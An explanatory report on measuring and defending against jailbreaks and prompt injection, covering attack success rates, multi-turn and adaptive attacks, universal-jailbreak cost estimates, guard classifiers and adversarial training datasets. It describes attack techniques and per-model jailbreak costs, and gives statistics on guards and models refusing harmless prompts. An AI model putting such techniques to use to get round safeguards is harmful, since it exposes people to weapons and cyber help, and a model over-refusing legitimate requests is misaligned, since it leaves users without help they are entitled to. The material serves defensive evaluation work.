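Published defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers adapted their attacks to each jailbreak and prompt-injection defence they tested. Defences with near-zero reported ASR on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. On a subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human red-teamers collectively succeeded every time. The researchers argue that failing to break a defence can never prove it robust.

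*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on AgentDojo. The strongest defences had a low attack success rate under static attacks and up to 50.0% under dynamic ones. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the static rate covers 420 cases and the dynamic rate covers 40 that the researchers selected as vulnerable. Running every dynamic attack on every case would have taken too many resources. If a defence failed on 20 of those 40 cases and on no others, its rate over all 420 would be about 5%. The experiment doesn't show where between these figures the real gap lies.

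### Attacks over several turns

Most public attacks consist of one message. People who want something from a chatbot usually keep talking.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, measured how much this matters. They tested four defences, all applied to Meta's Llama 3 8B, on 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three experienced red-teamers tried each request through an ordinary chat window, with at most 30 minutes each and no view of the model's internals. An attempt succeeded only if at least one human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the result harmful. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on the three defences they could download and counted a request as broken if any of them broke it.

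The human red-teamers beat this combined score by between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points. They also succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against the fourth defence, a closed system called Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack. A successful jailbreak took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Cygnet had looked stronger than one of the open defences under automated attack, but the red-teamers found it easier to break, so choosing between the two by their automated scores would have been a mistake, at least against these attackers.

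Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates too directly. The red-teamers differed from the automated attacks both in being human and in having several turns. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, which suggests the turns mattered, but nobody tested the same people with a single message. The 0% for Cygnet comes from its developers' paper, not from a rerun.

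These are 2024 results on a small model without any filters around it. In 2026 the security company Cisco tested 15 closed flagship models from five companies with about 30,000 single-turn prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Some of the results were:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
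|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Claude models | low single digits | 11–16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | relatively high | about 8% |

Multi-turn attacks sometimes succeed less often than single-turn ones. All three of Amazon's models had a lower ASR over several turns than on single messages, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn ASR of all 15 models. The two rates differed by at least 15 points for more than half of the models, so a single-turn score does not reliably predict the multi-turn one. Settings also affect the score. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn ASR of Grok 4.1 Fast, which was 88% without it. A developer reading a published score therefore needs to know whether it refers to the configuration they use.

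Some newer trackers measure attack success over repeated attempts. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports how often attackers compromise a model by prompt injection within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The best models hold up fairly well even over 15 attempts, which results from 2024 and 2025 gave little reason to expect.

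### Requests that are only arguably harmful

An ASR also depends on which requests the testers count as harmful. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to older test sets. Many items are ambiguous, because developers differ on whether to allow medical advice, arguments for extreme political views or violent fiction. Many are also dual-use, so a small change of wording turns them into ordinary questions. For example, one well-known test set includes a request for a bot that posts hate speech. Without the word "hate", this is a routine programming request that any model should help with, and the answer is about as useful to someone who wants to post hate speech.

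An attack success rate (ASR) can overstate or understate how dangerous an attack is. An attack that rephrases requests politely can score high only because it has turned them into acceptable questions. An average over mild and dangerous requests can also hide the cases that matter. If 90 of 100 requests are mild ones that a model always refuses and 10 concern weapons, an attack that works on half of the weapons requests has an ASR of 5%.

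ClearHarm contains 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, all intended by its authors to be useful only for causing harm. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose the categories and write the examples. They report that many jailbreaks that look strong on older sets got much less out of models on this one, but the release gives no figures. It doesn't mention any review by subject experts. The set is large enough for testing but, as they acknowledge, too small for training.

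A year after FAR.AI released ClearHarm, Timm and colleagues applied a similar standard to the technical half of their 360 requests, this time with outside experts rating them. They also sent each request to each model ten times without an attack, and counted the model as complying if any of the ten answers was harmful. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. No model complied with any of the other 180, which state their harmful purpose more openly. Because the models rarely comply with these requests without an attack, most of an attack's success on them is due to the attack.

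### What FAR.AI's comparison found

FAR.AI's study tries to avoid several of these problems. Timm and colleagues used clearly harmful requests and freshly written attacks, drawn from a pool too large for any provider to have patched completely. They assembled 1,000 of the 1,500 attacks at random, and a red-teamer assembled the other 500 by hand. An attack that passed the first screen had to work on at least half of 24 new requests in the domain to reach the final test with the 75% threshold.

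| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The difference between the random and expert columns shows what Timm and colleagues mean by treating public sources as a supply of mechanisms. The red-teamer used the same public building blocks as the random search, but had a success rate on Grok 4.5 about 12 times as high by choosing a few techniques that work and leaving out those that do nothing or interfere. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that a person could find the blocks for some of these jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. A developer who replays published prompts is therefore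 mostly testing whether someone has patched them, and has to recombine the techniques to learn how the model handles them.

The random search was still informative about where a model is weak. Across the ten combinations of domain and susceptible model, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A team without an expert could use random combinations to find the subjects where its model is weakest, as long as it doesn't treat the random success rate as an estimate of what an expert would achieve.

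Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because a separate filter blocks many biology requests. For both models, the provider's system blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model produced anything, but it blocked no explosives or cyber requests. A model can also withstand these attacks without a filter that blocks most requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider let most of the plain chemistry and explosives requests reach the model, and no universal jailbreak worked there either. Claude Fable 5's provider blocked all 360 requests. That is a good result on harmful requests, but the researchers report no test of harmless ones, so the study can't show how much legitimate chemistry or security work the same filter blocks.

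Newer versions were not always more robust. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models with no universal jailbreaks, also had none.

### What the cost estimates mean

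The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They describe an attacker who wants many jailbreaks. Someone who wants a single one can stop at the first success but has to make sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for this attacker as

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R.$$

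Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each candidate on $K_1=8$ requests, and a share $\bar s$ of the candidates passes this screen and goes on to a full test of $K=103$ requests. That is the number needed to distinguish an attack that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% (with a 5% chance of accepting a 75% attack and an 80% chance of recognising an 85% one). So the bracket is the expected number of attempts per candidate. There are $|V|$ candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction is the expected number of candidates the attacker goes through. $R$ is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if they are variations on one idea.

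The last factor is the most debatable. In a random search through a fixed pool, the expected number of tries depends on how many candidates work, not on how similar they are. The correction makes more sense as a guess about attackers who start from a different pool, where one lucky idea might be missing. It also fits poorly with the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), which counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each count is the sum of the table's two columns and includes near-duplicates.

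Under this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the screen and runs the full test on every candidate pays about five to eleven times as much. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24 and the estimate for the single-jailbreak attacker is $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. FAR.AI claims in its launch post that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this. The $58 refers to jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

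Every case in which no candidate works, including Grok 4.5 in biology, gets the same figure of $14,200. The formula would otherwise divide by zero, so the researchers replace the sum with about 3, because the chance of seeing no successes is below 5% when three or more are expected. The figure reflects how far the researchers searched, so it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

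No successes in 1,000 random attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, a pool of 100 million combinations would contain several hundred thousand universal jailbreaks. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, but it shows how little of the pool a test of this size covers.

### A floor for safeguards

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they tested chat and not agents, and that their costs are for an attacker who has their software. Their test also lacks dynamic attacks, so it is least informative about the two models with the best scores, where static attacks tend to stop working.

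FAR.AI has built this asymmetry into its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a model passes if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already defend against with publicly described methods. A model that passes has cleared what the launch post calls "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks develop, which will be necessary because developers would soon patch the specific prompts in a fixed list.

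The same reasoning applies when a smaller developer uses any public suite. An ASR of 40% on old published attacks is a clear reason not to release a model. If the ASR is 1%, the model resists the laziest attackers, but it may still be vulnerable to more determined ones.

### Private test sets and what they cost

Testers can keep some prompts private in case the published ones lose their value. FORTRESS, a test from the data company Scale AI, keeps about half of its prompts private. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 public prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime. Human red-teamers wrote them in March and April 2025 while attacking models from several companies in roughly equal shares, so that the prompts wouldn't be unfairly hard for one company's models. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response and a harmless prompt on a similar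 subject.

The risk score is the average share of those questions that a panel of three AI judges answers with yes, so it is not an ASR. A low risk score can come with more refusals of harmless prompts. On the public set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 out of 100 and refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05 and refused almost none.

The leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, uses 1,010 prompts, of which 510 are private "to prevent data contamination". On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 12.96 and DeepSeek-R1 74.39. If the leaderboard weights all prompts equally, the models would score about 12 and 71 on the private prompts alone, so these seem to be slightly easier than the public ones. Leakage can't be the reason, since both models were released before the prompts. For a newer model, a public score unusually low compared with the combined one would be a sign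 of leakage. The leaderboard gives only the combined score, but anyone can run the 500 public prompts and compare.

Private attacks also become less private with use, because testers reveal their prompts to a provider whenever they test its hosted model. Timm and colleagues gave the companies their successful attacks before publishing, so a second run of the same attacks would partly measure how well the companies had patched them. A generator that can produce new combinations stays useful longer than a fixed secret list.

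A small team can't run a private test on its own model, just as it can't run the jailbreaks that MLCommons withholds. It also can't check the items for the ambiguous or dual-use requests that Hollinsworth and colleagues found in public sets. A bad result comes without the failed examples, so the team can't train on them. MLCommons tries to reduce these problems by offering a public practice set alongside the private official one in its general safety benchmark. For the jailbreak benchmark, it lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers review the evidence, but most small developers are neither.

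Developers can, however, write their own private test set, and it doesn't have to be large. The study that found Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell from 91.0% to 33.8% used only 145 new prompts.

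## Training a guard classifier on published attacks

A team that knows which published attacks work on its model can train a guard classifier on those attacks. The model stays unchanged, so an application builder who can't retrain it can still add a guard.

### How to build a guard

1. Collect attacks, by downloading published prompts or running published attack code.
2. Label each example as harmful or harmless. For a large set, a language model can do the labelling while people check a sample.
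3. Add harmless prompts that look like attacks. If every bedtime story in the maths tutor's training data hides a homework question, the guard will probably learn to block bedtime stories, including one that a pupil simply wanted to hear.
4. Fine-tune a small model to predict the labels. The guards in this section range from small classifiers that a laptop processor can run to models with 9 billion parameters, which usually need a GPU.
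5. Set a threshold. Many guards give each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the product blocks the prompt. A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless prompts.
6. Test the guard on attack families that don't appear in the training data. Holding back a random tenth of the data is easier, but then the test prompts are close relatives of the training prompts.

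### WildGuard

An early and well-documented example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral 7B to answer three questions: whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the model refused. They released the guard and its 86,759 training examples:

| Source | Examples with a harmful prompt | Examples with a harmless prompt |
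|---|---|---|
| Plain requests written by language models | 22,575 | 8,948 |
| Similar requests rewritten with jailbreak tactics | 20,267 | 20,089 |
| Real conversations with chatbots | 944 | 944 |
| Prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets | 2,130 | 7,361 |

The remaining 3,501 examples are meant to teach the guard about awkward responses, such as those that comply but add a warning. For the second row, the researchers used GPT-4 to extract jailbreak tactics from public chat logs. They then applied random combinations of these tactics to nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a guard can't do well on these examples by flagging everything that looks like a jailbreak.

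GPT-4 also supplied many of the labels. On a sample of 500, it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time about whether the prompt was harmful. Three people labelled each prompt in the test set, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of a guard's apparent errors are matters of opinion.

Rao and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the jailbreak-style half of their test, WildGuard scored 85.5 out of 100, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4, 74.5 for the best earlier open guard, and 46.1 for Meta's Llama Guard 2.

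When the classifier was trained without the jailbreak-style examples, its score on jailbreak-style test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, but its average on five other public tests fell only from 86.1 to 84.6. The measured benefit is therefore mostly on attacks made in the same way as the training attacks. The other five tests contain few jailbreaks, so the small drop doesn't show that the attack data was useless elsewhere.

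The same caveat applies to WildGuard's best-known result, in which placing the guard in front of Tulu 2, an open-weight model, cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%. Llama Guard 2 cut it only to 53.1%. The 2,000 test attacks came from WildJailbreak, a dataset built with the same tactic-combining method as WildGuard's training data. Rao and colleagues therefore showed that a guard can learn to block a known kind of attack almost completely, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

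### Newer guards and the data behind them

Guards from 2025 and 2026 often reuse this material. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes guards that reason before giving a verdict, and it counts the test sets from WildGuard's dataset and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset as "in-domain". *UniGuard* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite examples from existing guard training sets as longer conversations and logs of AI agents at work. The model had its refusals removed, since the normal version might have refused to write the attacks.

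0DIN, a company that pays security researchers for attacks on commercial models, trained a much smaller guard. *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, describes the classifier, which has 560 million parameters and was trained on 68,935 prompts. About 58% of the prompts come from WildJailbreak, 36% are ordinary chats and 5% are attacks from 0DIN's collection. Of all the prompts, 72% are harmless, which the team considers critical for keeping false alarms down. The guard takes about 60 milliseconds to check a short prompt on a laptop processor.

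Silverstein and colleagues compared several guards on two public tests. For JailbreakBench, they used 100 harmless prompts and 338 published attacks that had worked on a model. They left out failed attacks because a failed jailbreak still contains a harmful request that a guard should flag.

| Guard | Attacks missed, JailbreakBench | False alarms, JailbreakBench | Harmful prompts missed, WildGuard's test | False alarms, WildGuard's test |
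|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45.0% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 34.9% | 3.8% |
| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 9.8% |

No guard is best at both catching harmful prompts and passing harmless ones. WildGuard misses almost no harmful prompts in JailbreakBench but flags nearly half of the harmless ones, which were designed to cover the same topics. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to recognise attack techniques, so it passes many harmful requests in WildGuard's test that use none. The comparison comes from a company that included its own guard, and all the guards ran at default settings.

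### Known prompts and new ones

The drops in accuracy between public and new prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* are somewhat misleading, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 31 points.

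The study also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts. The last two columns below give estimates, based on these figures, of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, assuming that it did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop in points | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
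|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
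| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

For the three guards that did best on public prompts, the drop is real and if anything slightly larger than reported. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the drop almost disappears, because this guard caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. With so few new prompts, differences of less than about 8 points could be due to chance.

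The study suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely, since their performance dropped the least. I read the numbers differently because these two guards flagged 34% and 36% of harmless prompts, and a builder who has to deal with the false alarms might agree.

Flagging a random third of all prompts would catch a third of the attacks, and these two caught about half. Qwen3Guard arguably did better, catching 30% of the new harmful prompts while flagging 9% of harmless ones.

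Some of the new prompts may also be mislabelled. For example, one prompt that the study presents as an attack asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A company trainer might ask the same question, so a guard that lets the prompt through has arguably made no mistake.

The study also found that Nemotron Safety and Granite Guardian 3.2 sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses respectively. This does no harm if the application reads only the verdict and never shows the guard's text to a user, but the builder has to decide what the application does when there is no verdict.

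Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse classifiers do on datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. He gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it read each prompt. With the usual random split into training and test data, the AUC was 0.996. When he instead held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

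A likely reason is that the classifier learns to recognise datasets. Six of them contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing the signals that identify a dataset, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. He tested simple classifiers, so the size of the gap may differ for fine-tuned guards.

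Fomin also left out whole classes of attack. Compared with leaving out one dataset at a time, accuracy on jailbreaks hardly changed (69.8% against 70.8%), but accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out one dataset at a time is therefore a reasonable minimum for the developer in step 6. It requires one training run per dataset, which takes minutes for Fomin's classifiers but could need a lot of compute for a 7-billion-parameter guard.

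### Whether guards share blind spots

Silverstein and colleagues claim that open guards "draw from a small, heavily overlapping pool of public datasets" and so tend to share blind spots. They give no survey to support this, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells both its private attack collection and a guard trained on that collection.

Their evidence comes from retraining SusFactor without the 3,426 attacks from 0DIN's collection, which raised the share of JailbreakBench attacks it missed from 12.1% to 77.5%. AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.733, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the whole change. But this was a single training run, and almost all of the remaining training attacks came from one public dataset, WildJailbreak, which is a narrow version of the "public pool".

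The losses were also concentrated in one type of attack. When trained without 0DIN's data, the guard missed 85% to 96% of attacks that add an optimised string of text to a request, compared with 32% of attacks that rephrase the request in fluent language. Optimised strings have been public since 2023, and 0DIN's collection contains attacks in the same style. The experiment shows that a guard may miss a class of attack left out of its training data. It doesn't show that a developer would have to buy the missing examples, because published attack code could have produced them.

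Independent evidence supports the first half of the claim, that developers reuse the same datasets. *UniGuard* and *Safety Through Reasoning* both reuse them, and Rao and colleagues drew on human-written prompts that also went into the first Aegis dataset. The datasets don't seem to contain many attacks copied from each other. Fomin found no duplicate malicious prompts across his 18 datasets.

The evidence on shared blind spots is mixed. In the study of public and new prompts, 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guards tested. If the guards' mistakes were independent, the expected number would be about 140, given how often each guard missed harmful prompts. So the guards tend to fail on the same prompts. Shared training data could explain this, but hard prompts would have the same effect even if every guard had its own training data. Separating the two explanations would require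 training similar guards on different data and comparing their mistakes.

Other comparisons find large differences between guards. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 of them across eight domains and found that they specialise, with some much better in one domain than in another. Fomin's results for two of Meta's guards show the same thing:

| Type of input | Caught by Prompt Guard 2 | Caught by Llama Guard |
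|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Prompt injections | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract a secret password | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 0.4% | 3.0% |

A builder who runs both guards and blocks whatever either one flags would catch nearly all the plain harmful requests and password attempts, with false alarms on at most 3.4% of harmless prompts. The pair would still be weak against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and would miss more than a third of the injections even if the two guards never caught the same one.

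### Describing attacks instead of training on them

A developer without the data or time to train a guard can ask a general-purpose model whether a prompt is an attack. Published taxonomies might help, since they describe the classes of attack in words.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, tested whether a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques helps GPT-5 detect jailbreak attempts. They had 48 master's students attack a small Italian language model, sorted the techniques into seven families, and selected 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had worked. GPT-5 read the user's messages and judged whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 60 of the 91 attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. The taxonomy helped in 13 cases and hurt in 2. A split at least this uneven would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the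 taxonomy made no difference.

However, the test contained no harmless conversations, so the taxonomy may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using patterns from the same student attacks, so it probably fits the test better than it would fit new attacks.

Fomin ran a similar comparison that does include harmless prompts, with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and prompt injections instead of jailbreaks:

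| Instructions to the judge | Prompt injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names the class of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the class doubled the detection rate without adding false alarms, which supports the idea that a taxonomy helps. The security analyst version would clearly score best on a test made up only of attacks, but it flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Fomin's trained classifier caught 68.2% of attacks with 3.4% false alarms, so training still worked much better than description on this small model. Neither experiment shows how a frontier model with a good taxonomy would compare with a trained guard.

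### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks make up about half of most test sets, or at least a large share, but usually only a small share of real traffic. Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its guard catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. The guard raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900), so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

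In general, if a share $p$ of requests are attacks, the guard catches a share $R$ of them, and it flags a share $F$ of harmless requests, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. With the Wilson interval from the section on testing, the developer would need about 4,300 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show that a guard meets that standard, and JailbreakBench has 100 harmless prompts.

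A 1% false alarm rate is realistic for current guards on ordinary prompts. In WildGuard's test, SusFactor flagged 1.0% of the harmless prompts that didn't resemble attacks, Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and WildGuard 2.4%. On harmless prompts that did resemble attacks, the rates were 24.2%, 5.7% and 8.6%, respectively. 0DIN wrote in the post announcing its guard that if 1% of prompts are attacks, about nine in ten of the guard's alarms are false.

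0DIN recommends blocking automatically only above a strict threshold and sending less certain cases to a person. In the example, reviewing every alarm at one minute each would take about 18 hours a day, which a small team can't do. But a product with 1,000 requests a day and the same share of attacks would have about ten false alarms, which one person could review in about ten minutes. False alarms are therefore easier to handle for small products than for large ones, as long as a person makes the decision.

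If the guard blocks requests automatically and has a 1% false-alarm rate, someone who sends 300 harmless requests a month has about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful block in that time, assuming false alarms are random. False alarms are probably more common on some topics, so a nurse who asks about overdoses will be wrongly blocked far more often than someone who asks for recipes. Raising the threshold reduces these blocks but lets more attacks through. The threshold is harder to adjust in WildGuard or Llama Guard, which return a verdict instead of a calibrated score.

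Developers usually measure over-refusal by running harmless prompts through the guard, or through the whole product, and counting how many it blocks. The result depends heavily on which prompts they choose. WildGuard flagged 45% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 5.4% of those in its own test. When Rao and colleagues put WildGuard in front of Tulu 2 and sent 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, the system refused one (0.4%).

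The false alarm rate also depends on the type of text. Fomin's classifier flagged 0.8% of ordinary business emails when its training data included other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% when it didn't. A published false alarm rate may therefore not apply to a product that handles invoices or medical notes.

They can easily measure their own false alarm rate, though, by running the guard for a week without blocking anything and recording what it flags. Attacks are so rare that nearly everything it flags will be harmless, so the share of traffic flagged will be close to the false alarm rate. In the example above, the guard flags 1.09% of all traffic, and its true false alarm rate is 1%. This estimate becomes unreliable if attacks become common, so someone should still read a sample of the flagged requests.

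## Training the model itself on published attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself, so, unlike a guard classifier, it comes with the model when someone downloads it.

Developers train models on published attacks in two ways. They can pair a fixed collection of attacks with refusals and fine-tune the model on the pairs, or they can run a published attack algorithm against the model throughout training, so that the attacks change as the model does. A fixed collection takes less compute and is easier to share, while an algorithm finds weaknesses the model still has.

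### WildJailbreak, a fixed collection

WildJailbreak, which supplied 58% of SusFactor's training prompts, is the best-documented fixed collection. Jiang, Rao and colleagues explain in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) how they built it from jailbreaks that real users had tried.

The researchers started with two public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept a prompt if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged its conversation and the prompt drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, which left about 16,850 prompts. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, and GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and new ones. It found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics by merging near-duplicates. The most common was a fictional scenario (15.5%).

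The users' prompts contained 6.3 tactics each on average. Samples from three earlier public datasets for safety training contained about two, so a model trained on those datasets would rarely have seen a complicated jailbreak.

To turn the tactics into training data, a language model rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters then removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. The researchers rewrote harmless requests in the same way, which gave four types of example, about 262,000 in total:

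| Type of prompt | Examples | Reply the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Plain harmless request that resembles a harmful one | 50,050 | Helpful answer |
| Harmful request rewritten as a jailbreak | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Harmless request rewritten to look like a jailbreak | 78,706 | Helpful answer |

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals, plus 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak (50,000 of each type). They also trained versions with only some of the types. In the table, "older jailbreaks" are human-written prompts from a separate public collection called Do Anything Now. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks that the model refused.

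| Safety data added | ASR, plain harmful requests | ASR, older jailbreaks | ASR, WildJailbreak's test attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public safety datasets | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
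| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak, rewritten prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The model trained on all four types did well in every column. The 1.7% figure is the least informative because its test attacks came from the same method as the training attacks. The 14.0% on older jailbreaks is better evidence of generalisation, although those are also prompts that people wrote by hand for chatbots. None of the tests used optimised strings, multi-turn conversations, or attacks adapted to the trained model.

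The earlier public datasets included prompts from the collection of older jailbreaks. Training on them cut the success rate of those older attacks by more than half but hardly changed the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks. Adding only the older jailbreaks to the training data had a similar effect (27.3% of the older attacks and 68.3% of WildJailbreak's succeeded). The model had apparently learned to refuse little besides the older prompts.

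Leaving out the harmless examples made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A developer could easily miss this by testing only on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that use alarming words but no jailbreak tactics. The same model refused 10.0% of those questions, against 8.4% for the model without any safety data, a difference of four questions out of 250.

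The harmless examples also seem to have made the model more robust. The older jailbreaks worked 44.3% of the time when the safety data contained only harmful rewritten prompts, and 16.0% of the time when it also contained harmless ones. A likely explanation is that a model trained on both can't succeed by refusing every oddly styled prompt and has to identify the underlying request. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the experiment needs repeating.

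Jiang and colleagues conclude that the training had minimal impact on general ability. Compared with the model without safety data, the model trained on all four types did better on three of the nine ability tests and worse on six. The largest drops on knowledge and reasoning tests were 2.6 points. Scores rose and fell irregularly as the researchers added safety data, with the maths score ranging from 29.5% to 33.5%, which looks more like noise than a steady loss. A real loss of a point or two would be hard to see in these results.

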